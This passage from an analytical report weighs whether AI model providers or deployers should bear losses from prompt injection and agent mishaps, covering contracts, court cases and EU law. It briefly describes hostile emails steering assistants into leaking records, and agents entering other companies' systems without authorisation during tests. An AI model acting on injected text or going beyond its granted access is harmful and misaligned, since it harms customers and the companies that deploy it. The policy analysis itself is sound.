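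The provider also has better information. It can study attacks on many customers and has its own test results, while a retailer sees only its own email. The obvious remedy is to make the provider share what it knows, which is cheaper than making it pay for all the harm, but this helps only deployers who can use the information. A small shop that learns an attacker succeeds 2% of the time within 15 attempts still has to work out what that means for its refunds.

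Finally, the provider profits from every deployer and can spread the cost of harm across all of them through its prices. A claim that would hardly affect a big AI company could bankrupt a retailer. But deployers profit too, usually by saving wages, and they can buy insurance. A provider that charges by the token would also have to raise the price of every token, whether the model was writing a birthday message or approving a refund, so careful and low-risk customers would subsidise the others. A deployer that pays for its own accidents has a reason to avoid the risky uses in particular.

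### Arguments for holding the deployer responsible

One expert in the survey, who has worked for a deployer, argues that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy leaks because they control the data and the permissions. The deployer picks the model, negotiates the terms, and decides what to log, how long to keep it, and who can open which records. It is also the only company with a direct relationship to the people whose data could leak. In this expert's view, responsibility "should track control over exposure", and providers have secondary duties, such as setting safe defaults.

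That argument is persuasive for the retailer, which decided that its support assistant could open any customer's record, but less so for a company that bought a finished assistant and can do little except switch it off. Controlling data also does not stop an assistant from inventing a refund.

The deployer also knows what the model will be used for, which is the best argument in the vendors' guides for holding the deployer responsible. The provider therefore shouldn't have to write a hospital's rules, but it should still foresee that customers will connect the model to email and payments, especially if it sells the software for doing so.

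The last argument is that deployers choose to take a known risk. ekr (2026) writes in the working draft *ai security policy* that it is "not known how to completely secure agentic AI systems". A retailer that reads such warnings and still connects an agent to its customer records has accepted some risk in exchange for lower costs.

However, the retailer's customers did not accept the risk, so the retailer's choice to accept it can't justify leaving them with the loss. The retailer may also have no figures for how often its model fails. The provider made a similar choice when it sold the model knowing about the flaw. If knowingly taking a risk for profit makes a company responsible, both companies are partly responsible.

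### The least-cost avoider

These arguments give each company reasons to act, but no way to determine how much each should do. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. One way to do so is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to skip the rest.

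Under the least-cost avoider test, responsibility falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else caused the flaw. A model might wrongly grant a refund because of poor training, but if the retailer can cap refunds with a few lines of code, the retailer is the least-cost avoider. When a model reads characters that are invisible to people, each deployer could strip them out cheaply, but if thousands of deployers need the same code, the provider can probably write it once for less.

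Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the test by asking which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. With an AI model, neither company has all the figures for that comparison, since the provider knows what retraining would cost and each deployer knows what an accident would cost.

Calabresi's test is easiest to use when one precaution is clearly the cheapest. But often both parties can reduce the same harm and neither can eliminate it, a situation economists call bilateral care. The sensible combination of precautions then depends on how much each one reduces the harm beyond what the other party's precautions already achieve.

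### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose prompt injection costs each deployer $20,000 a year. The provider can spend $10m a year on retraining, which halves every deployer's losses. Each deployer can spend $5,000 a year on permission limits, which cut its losses by 80%. If both act, and the limits work equally well against the remaining attacks, retraining reduces a deployer's losses to $10,000 and the limits reduce them further to $2,000.

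| Precaution | With 2,000 deployers | With 10,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Losses of $40m | Losses of $200m |
| Retraining alone | Saves $20m, costs $10m, net $10m | Saves $100m, costs $10m, net $90m |
| Permission limits alone | Saves $32m, costs $10m, **net $22m** | Saves $160m, costs $50m, net $110m |
| Both | Saves $36m, costs $20m, net $16m | Saves $180m, costs $60m, **net $120m** |

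With 2,000 deployers, permission limits alone are best, and adding retraining wastes money. With 10,000, it is best to do both. For any number of deployers $N$, the net savings in dollars are

$$S_{\text{limits}} = 11{,}000N, \qquad S_{\text{both}} = 13{,}000N - 10{,}000{,}000$$

The two are equal when $N$ is 5,000. Above that number, retraining is worth adding because its cost is fixed, while the cost of limits rises with each deployer.

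The best choice also depends on how many deployers install limits. Retraining saves $10,000 for a deployer without limits but only $2,000 for one with them. If 750 of the 2,000 deployers never install limits, retraining saves those 750 a total of $7.5m and the other 1,250 a total of $2.5m. The combined $10m equals the cost of retraining. If more than 750 don't install limits, the provider should retrain, even though it would have been cheaper for the deployers to install them.

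A different product can reverse the result. An email assistant needs broad access to work at all, so limiting its access might cut losses by only 20%. The limits would then cost $5,000 and save $4,000, so they wouldn't be worth buying. Retraining would be worthwhile if there were more than 1,000 deployers.

Who bears the losses affects which precautions the companies take. If deployers bear them all, each will install limits, but the provider gains nothing by retraining. This gives the best result with 2,000 deployers, but falls $10m short of the best result with 10,000. If the provider covers every loss, it will retrain in both cases, but the deployers have no reason to pay for limits. The net saving is then $10m with 2,000 deployers and $90m with 10,000, both lower than when deployers bear the losses.

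A better rule is for the provider to compensate only deployers that installed limits, which gives every deployer a reason to install them. With 2,000 deployers, the provider owes $8m a year and won't spend $10m on retraining to save $4m. With 10,000, it owes $40m, so spending $10m to save $20m makes sense. At both scales, the companies choose the option with the lowest total cost.

Applying the rule costs money, because somebody has to check whether each deployer's limits were adequate. The example also assumes that companies bear the losses. If the person whose address leaked bears them instead and can't recover them from anyone, neither company has a financial reason to take precautions beyond protecting its reputation.

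### Buyers who can't compare models

With 10,000 deployers, the provider might retrain even without any rule. Retraining would save each deployer with limits $2,000 a year, so the provider could charge each of them $1,500 more, collect $15m, and spend $10m of it on retraining. Everyone would be better off, as long as the deployers believed the retraining worked.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, so buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

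Something similar could happen to robust models. Suppose deployers think that only one in three providers claiming to have retrained a model has made it safer. A $2,000 improvement is then worth about $667 to them. The provider could collect at most $6.7m from 10,000 deployers, which is less than the $10m it would spend on retraining. A provider that made the claim without retraining could collect the same amount without that expense.

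Unlike car buyers, deployers of hosted models also have trouble checking what they bought. Zhou and colleagues note that customers can see what the provider served only through the paid interface. A deployer may choose a model for its published robustness and later receive a different one, particularly if it buys through a reseller. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware methods of protecting customers against a provider, and did not find any that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations they examined covered, from the customer's side, whether the provider delivers and bills for the model it promised.

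A deployer can still send test attacks through the interface and count how many work. But thousands of small companies would each pay for much the same test, and few have the skill to design a good one. An independent organisation could run the test once and publish the results.

The market for models hasn't collapsed as Akerlof's used-car market does. Providers spend money on robustness, and some publish detailed results. They have other reasons to do so, because they run their own products on the same models and have reputations to protect. A more plausible worry is that they invest too little, or concentrate on whatever the best-known benchmark measures. Akerlof noted that sellers can counter the problem with guarantees. A provider that promised to pay for successful injections would lose money if its model were weak, so the promise would be more convincing than a claim that the model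 is robust.

But such a guarantee creates the reverse problem, because the provider can't easily see how carefully each deployer has set its permissions. Careless deployers would be the most eager to buy, and careful ones could become less careful once somebody else was paying. So a provider would want to attach conditions, like the conditional rule in the example.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

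If companies won't take enough care by themselves, a government could require it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of what happens next. A general-purpose developer, corresponding to the provider, first brings a product to safety level $\beta_0$. A specialist, corresponding to the deployer, can then raise it to $\beta_1$. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Their profits are

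$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta) r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where $G$ is the provider, $D$ is the deployer, $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety, and $\delta$ is the provider's share. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety is for each. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the provider's model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both. Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1. If the provider and deployer also split revenue evenly and can't renegotiate, the formulas give these results.

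| Minimum level required | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without rules, the provider and the deployer each contribute 0.25 to safety, and the finished product is already safer than a minimum of 0.49 would require. If a rule sets that minimum for the finished product, the provider stops investing because it knows the deployer must reach 0.49 whatever the provider does. The deployer then does all the safety work for almost no profit and has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the product ends up less safe than it was with no rule.

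With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the deployer alone has this effect. If the minimum is lower, the provider has no reason to cut back, because it would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum of 0.5 or higher can't reduce safety below the original level. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum is harmful in this way for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the provider's share is larger.

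With strict enough requirements on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more, as the last row of the table shows. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because once the provider had invested 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.313 by adding 0.25 but only 0.25 by adding 0.5. The provider would expect this and invest less. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other to invest. Laufer and colleagues think this could explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

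They also simulated a provider with three specialists, in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe. Regulating only the provider made all three slightly safer. Regulating both the provider and the specialists kept that gain and made the least safe product safer still.

The model is a reason to be wary of rules that cover only deployers, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in practice. It assumes that a deployer can make up for anything the provider leaves out by spending enough. That is roughly true of a retailer that can restrict its assistant to five actions, but much less true of a company selling an email assistant. The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which requires buyers to be able to tell which products are safer. If they can't, the provider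 may already be investing little in safety, and so have less investment to withdraw.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked experts who is responsible for addressing AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. 103 of them reported expertise in AI security vulnerabilities.

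For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, gives the definition they used. Responsibility combined three things:

- **Obligation:** how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk.
- **Capability:** how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
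- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

General-purpose developers, the study's term for providers, received median scores of 4 to 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

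One expert argued that deployers should manage security. According to this expert, the prevailing view is that model developers are "primarily responsible" for security vulnerabilities. The expert called blaming developers "wrong-headed" because the vulnerability is in the whole AI system and no system is expected to secure itself, and added that it is hard to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for their vulnerabilities.

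This argument is partly right, since somebody has to secure the whole system. But asking a provider to make its model harder to fool is different from expecting the model to secure itself. Software vendors are also hard to hold responsible in current practice, but that may be a poor guide to what should happen. The expert also made a large exception by counting developers as deployers when they offer their models as a service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do that, so on this view they could still be responsible for much of what they sell.

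Another expert blamed an "inherent systemic architectural flaw" in models, which is that they process all prompts in the same way, whoever wrote them. This expert concluded that only safeguards outside the model can help, although they will sometimes fail. The experiments with differently trained models suggest that this is too pessimistic about training. A single score for responsibility is hard to interpret because someone who holds this expert's view could give the provider a high score for causing the problem and a low one for being able to fix it.

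Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the three parts of responsibility separately. A score of 5 for the provider could therefore mean that it caused the flaw, that it can reduce the harm, or that it should take the lead. None of these is the same as owing compensation. The scores also aren't shares of a total, so an expert could give both the provider and the deployer a 5. Those scores would show that the expert considers both important, but not how to divide the cost between them.

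The categories are also broad. "AI security vulnerabilities" includes flaws in hardware and programming tools as well as prompt injection, while unsafe tool calls and hallucinated actions have no separate category. Some experts may have had trouble separating the roles. In a comment about misinformation, one suggested that the others were confusing developers with deployers because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both.

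The experts were also not a random sample. Many were recruited through professional networks or nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. Among those who named an employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though it didn't influence the data or the analysis. A bank is more likely to deploy models than to train them, so it has some interest in a finding that developers are responsible.

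Expert agreement carries less weight on this question than it would on a purely factual one. Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreements about responsibility "largely normative", meaning that they come from different views about what is fair and more data wouldn't resolve them. They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others, so they want developers and governments to keep primary responsibility.

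The study didn't cover which safeguards work or what they cost, and Calabresi's test depends on both. Even if every expert had named the provider, that wouldn't show whether spending $10m on retraining prevents more harm than spending it on permission limits.

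## Contracts and court cases

In practice, the provider's standard contract has usually divided a loss before anyone asks the economists' question of who could have prevented it most cheaply. Small deployers mostly accept that contract with a click. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but their contracts aren't public, so the published terms show only what a company gets if it doesn't negotiate.

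### The standard terms

OpenAI's business customers agree to a general services agreement and to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products and override the agreement if the two conflict. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its machine-written summary, the agreement still limits a customer's claims to a year's payments and excludes indirect losses, as the May 2025 version did. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover similar topics. Google Cloud sells access to Google's own models and hosts other companies' models, so it is both a provider and a cloud platform.

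These companies have recently added clauses about agents. Google Cloud introduced terms for agent services in April 2025. Its customers already had to cover its legal costs in some cases, and in October 2026 it extended that duty to breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI added its clause on agents in a change that ConductAtlas recorded on 30 September 2026.

In the table, "indemnity" means a promise to pay the other side's costs if a third party sues it. The OpenAI column combines the current service terms with the May 2025 agreement.

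| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks outputs? | The customer | The customer, who must also tell users to check facts | Google warns of inaccurate output and makes the customer responsible for its use of safety filters |
| Who answers for agents' actions? | The customer | The customer, as part of all activity under its account | Google defines agents as acting "on behalf of Customer" |
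| What does the provider warrant? | That its services broadly match their documentation | Nothing about quality or accuracy | Nothing, as far as the law allows |
| How much can it owe? | 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 12 months' fees, even for negligence | A limited amount |
| What does its indemnity cover? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
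| What does the customer's indemnity cover? | Claims about its application or content, among others | Claims about its inputs or certain misuse | Claims about its data or applications, among others |

OpenAI's clause on agents applies to its own agent products. Customers decide what access to give agents and are "responsible for actions they [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also set limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for any purchases the agents make. These duties match OpenAI's advice to developers, but unlike the advice, the contract makes customers responsible for the results.

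A retailer that rents another company's model through Google Cloud may be in a weaker position still. If the model comes with separate terms, Google accepts no liability for the retailer's use of it. The retailer then has to seek compensation from the model's supplier, whose terms may be no more generous.

### What a retailer could recover after an injection

Neither OpenAI's service terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms mention prompt injection, so the general clauses would apply. Suppose the retailer's support assistant runs on an Anthropic model and leaks customer records after reading a hostile email. The leak costs the retailer $50,000, of which $30,000 is lost sales, and the retailer has paid Anthropic $6,000 in the past year. Anthropic's terms exclude lost business, which leaves $20,000. Under the cap, the retailer could recover at most the $6,000 it paid, or 12% of its loss.

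Even to get that much, the retailer would need a legal ground for its claim. It couldn't rely on a warranty, because Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and doesn't promise they are error-free. It could claim negligence, but the cap applies to negligence and product liability too, even where the damage was foreseeable. The limits apply only as far as the law permits. Courts often refuse to enforce them when the provider committed fraud or caused harm deliberately, but the provider does neither in an ordinary prompt injection.

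A cap based on fees also has little to do with how much harm a model can cause. An assistant that processes a few hundred valuable refunds may use very little computing, so its deployer pays little and can recover little. A retailer that picks a smaller, cheaper model may face more successful attacks and have a lower cap.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave a deployer slightly more scope to claim against OpenAI. Its liability cap didn't apply to gross negligence, though that is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. OpenAI also warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". According to its guide for agent builders, the model ranks developers' messages above users', so a retailer could argue that a model that followed instructions in a stranger's email didn't match the documentation. OpenAI could answer that the same guide warns about prompt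 injection. The retailer might have a stronger argument if the documentation included a specific promise about robustness.

Under another exception, OpenAI could be liable for indirect losses if it failed to follow its own security measures, but the cap would still apply. The retailer would also have to show that those measures covered the model's resistance to hostile text, though the agreement describes them as protecting the security of OpenAI's services.

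Under the standard terms, a deployer could therefore recover at most a small part of a typical prompt injection loss. A large customer with a negotiated contract might recover more.

These terms partly support the suspicion that providers refuse responsibility for model flaws when accepting it would cost them money. The terms show that providers don't accept the cost of prompt injection. They are much weaker evidence that providers designed them to avoid that cost, because software companies used disclaimers and fee-based liability caps long before language models existed.

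### The risk that providers do accept

Providers do promise to cover copyright claims, which customers can't easily prevent. If someone sues a customer claiming that a model's output infringes copyright, the provider will usually defend the claim and pay any damages. Customers can't inspect the training data, so Google Cloud also covers claims about the data it used to train its models. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the liability cap doesn't apply to these payments.

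OpenAI's promise to pay doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant safety features, if the customer should have known that the output was infringing, or if the claim concerns output combined with someone else's product. Google has similar conditions about filters and source citations.

This closely resembles the rule in the earlier invented example, where the provider compensates only deployers that have installed permission limits. It shows that providers can write a conditional guarantee for a risk that comes partly from training and partly from use, and that they need to check only the customers who make a claim.

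Prompt injection would be harder for a provider to cover than copyright claims, whose size depends mainly on what the model produced. The size of an injection loss depends on which records and payments the deployer connected to the model, and one successful malicious email could lead to claims from thousands of deployers at once. A provider could manage both problems by capping its payments and requiring specific limits on tools. Providers leave such a guarantee out of their standard terms by commercial choice, which may be prudent while attack rates remain hard to predict.

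### People who signed nothing

The customer whose address leaked never agreed to the liability cap in the retailer's contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. A contract generally can't take away an outsider's right to sue, so the customer could sue the retailer, the provider or both, and neither could use the cap as a defence.

If the customer sued OpenAI, the indemnity in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would require the retailer to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages for any claim related to the retailer's application. The liability cap doesn't apply to this duty, and the clause has no exception for cases where OpenAI's model was partly at fault. So the retailer might recover at most a year's payments from OpenAI but owe it an unlimited amount for the same leak.

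Anthropic asks its customers to cover claims related to their inputs, which it defines as anything a customer or its users submit to the model. The hostile email would probably count, because the retailer's software submitted it. The customer doesn't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. This exception gives a retailer more protection than OpenAI's clause does, though Anthropic and the retailer could dispute whether careless training is a violation of law.

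An indemnity protects the provider only if the company that gave it can pay. If a large leak bankrupts the retailer, the provider has to pay the outsider's damages itself. Providers therefore still have some reason to prevent the largest losses, even under contracts this favourable.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have dealt more with what companies owe outsiders than with what providers owe deployers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the website gave the real policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer.

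British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled against Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) says the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. However, the tribunal used that phrase to describe what the airline's argument amounted to, and rejected the argument.

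The decision is good evidence that a deployer can't avoid responsibility for what its assistant tells customers. It doesn't address the provider's liability, because Moffatt and Air Canada were the only parties. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was and the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. A small claims tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

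### The German ruling on Google's summaries

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued, among other things, that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both arguments and held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A search company can argue that listing other people's pages only helps users find them, but Google's summaries rewrite those pages, so the court treated the summaries as Google's own words.

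Schneier wrote later that month about what would follow "if the German ruling holds", so a higher court might still have changed it. Google's position was also simpler than most. It both trained the model and published the summaries, so the court didn't have to choose between a provider and a deployer.

The reasoning could still matter to deployers. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users that a model's factual claims may be false. This warning might not protect the retailer from a shopper who relied on a wrong answer, since the German court didn't accept a similar defence from Google. A deployer could then be liable to its users for a false statement and have no claim against the provider, which had told it in the contract not to rely on the output.

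Schneier thinks liability would push Google to invest until serious errors are very rare. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second, assuming that each of its five trillion annual searches produces a summary and that 10% of summaries contain mistakes. The first assumption makes the figure too high, and most mistakes harm nobody. But a company liable for even a small fraction of that number would have a strong reason to improve its model. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

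### The lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI is also facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 30 September 2026). OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July, but Hugging Face's chief executive said that summer that he had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. OpenAI both trained and ran those models, so a case about that kind of intrusion would concern its duty to outsiders, not to customers.

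According to Kovacs, Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. The question remains open for claims by third parties, but Anthropic's standard terms settle much more of it between Anthropic and its customers.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits but generally requires intent. In a prompt injection, the attacker has that intent, but the victim may never find them, and neither the provider nor the retailer meant to leak anything. In the break-ins during security tests, no person meant the agents to enter those companies' systems.

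In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think liability is still possible. They point to a part of the Act that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software, and left it a route to the internet. They also note that, when they wrote, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

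Recklessness doesn't fully solve the problem, because the cited provision allows the damage to be reckless but still requires the access to be intentional. In both cited precedents, the defendant meant to access the computers involved. One is the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, who released a self-replicating program that spread much further than he expected. In the other, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote update to a customer's car. OpenAI told its models to hack, but inside a test environment that it believed was isolated. For the provision to apply, a court would have to treat an instruction to attack one target as intent to enter another.

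On 5 August 2026, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts. The Independent Tribune points out that the agents acted for human users, so the ruling may not apply to an agent that acts without anyone's permission.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence fits these accidents better because it doesn't require intent. An injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused the damage. Experts consulted by the Independent Tribune expect most civil claims to allege negligence, and note that foreseeability becomes easier to prove as more incidents occur.

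For prompt injection, foreseeability should be fairly easy to establish, since OpenAI warns developers about it in its own guides. The parties would argue more about what counts as reasonable care. If the same attacks succeed 20 times as often against one provider's model as against a competitor's, a court could treat the difference as evidence of poor training. It could also find a retailer careless for giving an assistant that reads strangers' emails access to every customer's record. If both were negligent, the court could divide the damages between them.

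Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, and often doesn't require proof that its maker was careless. A person could argue that a model was defective because a safer design was available. However, courts don't always treat software as a product, and these claims usually cover injury and property damage better than purely financial loss. Product liability would therefore suit someone hurt by a machine that an AI agent controls better than someone whose address leaked.

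The Independent Tribune quotes a comparison with a homeowner who sues the shop that sold a faulty product, after which the shop sues the manufacturer. This order fits AI cases well, since an injured customer usually knows the deployer's name but not the model's. But under standard AI terms, the deployer has largely agreed in advance not to recover its loss from the provider.

### Whether an AI agent is its deployer's agent

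Schneier argues that AI agents are legally agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries its employees write and is bound by contracts a human agent signs in its name. If it could avoid liability by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason to replace employees with software even where the software did worse work.

This rule is persuasive when applied to the retailer's customers, because it gives them an identifiable company to sue and doesn't require them to prove which part of the system failed. It also works when someone deceives the model. If a caller tricks an employee into reading out a customer's address, the employee is still doing the employer's work, though badly, and the employer is often liable. The retailer shouldn't be less liable because the caller deceived a model instead.

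The comparison with employees is less helpful when an agent does something far outside its task. Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do, and a court might decide that a research agent that breaks into a government website has gone beyond its role. The victim could still sue a human employee, but an AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so the victim would have nobody to sue unless the law held the deployer or the provider liable on another ground.

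It is also unclear who deploys a personal assistant. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility if its AI buys something a customer doesn't want. But the customer gives such an agent its instructions and access to money, so a court could treat the customer as the deployer. OpenAI's terms treat users of its agents this way, making the user "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". Schneier's rule protects people who deal with a company's agent much better than it protects people who use an agent themselves.

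The rule also doesn't cover what the deployer can claim from the provider. An employer that pays for a temporary worker's mistake may be able to recover the money from the staffing agency if the agency concealed a known problem. Similarly, the retailer could be liable to its customers and still recover some or all of the loss from OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether it can do so depends mostly on its contract, which small retailers usually can't negotiate.

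None of these rulings decides whether a provider owes a deployer compensation for a prompt injection, and a dispute that did raise the question might never reach a public court. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge, and the summary of the agreement that replaced it lists the same requirement. Anthropic also requires arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and San Francisco for most others, and bars customers from joining class actions. If the same malicious email harmed a thousand retailers, each would have to bring a separate case and could recover at most a year's fees. A win for one retailer wouldn't bind the arbitrator in another's case.

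## Statutes and proposed laws

Under a standard contract, the deployer bears most of the loss from an injection attack, but a legislature can change that division or give injured third parties a claim that no contract can remove. The European Union has passed several laws that do some of this, though the duties most relevant to these flaws don't apply yet, while the United States mostly has proposals.

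### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, and another for AI systems, which are finished applications. Article 3 defines the provider of a model or system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes.

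A company that builds an application on somebody else's model can therefore be a provider. If the retailer builds its support assistant on Anthropic's model, Anthropic is the model provider, and the retailer is both the provider and the deployer of the system. If the retailer buys a finished assistant, the seller is the system provider and the retailer is only a deployer. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, and they apply to a software company that provides a system even if it rents the model.

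Model providers' duties under the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Article 53 requires them to give system providers enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. A retailer could reasonably argue that a tendency to follow hidden instructions is a limitation, but Annex XII, which sets the minimum contents, covers matters such as input formats, licences and training data, and doesn't mention how the model performed under attack. A different annex requires providers of the most capable models to include evaluation results in the documents they keep ready for regulators. The attack success rate would help a retailer choose a model, but it may reach only the regulator unless the provider publishes it.

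Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations belongs in this category. Providers must test these models with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattacks. The cybersecurity duty mostly concerns theft and leaks of the model itself. A systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread along the supply chain, so one leaked address is far too minor to count. A web page that hijacks thousands of agents running on the same model might qualify, and the provider would then have to reduce the risk as well as document it.

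### Article 15 and its delay

Article 15 comes much closer to describing prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance", and it includes "model flaws" among the weaknesses that security measures must address where appropriate. It also requires resilience against errors, which covers some mistakes that involve no attacker. The system provider must meet these requirements.

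The retailer's assistant is probably not in the high-risk category, which includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The job candidate in David C's example, who hides a line in a CV, would be attacking a high-risk system. The company that built the scoring software would have to make it resist such attacks, even if the company can't retrain the underlying model. Under Article 25, anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the builder the information, technical access and assistance it needs to comply. The supplier doesn't have to make the model more robust.

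None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The law firm Cooley says the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

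When the delay ends, the Act will place its clearest duty to withstand hijacking on the company that builds the application. The company that trained the model will mainly have to document it, unless the model poses a systemic risk. This is defensible for a hiring tool, whose builder can limit what the model decides, but it gives model providers little legal reason to improve training for everyone else who uses their models.

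### The new Product Liability Directive

Unlike the AI Act, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) entitles an injured person to compensation. It doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies market or put into service from that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

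The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, include software used through the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. They don't mention general-purpose models separately, but a component can be any intangible item or connected service that a product needs to function, and a rented model fits that description well. The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. A company whose assistant invented a false answer might therefore argue that the answer was only information. That argument would be harder to make if the assistant had deleted something.

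Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. PocketOS could not have used the directive, because it is a company and lost business data. The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt's unpaid airline refund either, because that was a purely financial loss.

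The customer whose address leaked would also have no claim under the directive, which does not cover privacy infringements alone. They would have to rely on EU data protection law, which the directive leaves intact. Under that law, the retailer would usually be the main target because it decided how to use the data. A model provider that only processes the data on the retailer's behalf is liable if it broke its own duties or ignored the retailer's instructions.

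### A consumer's claim, step by step

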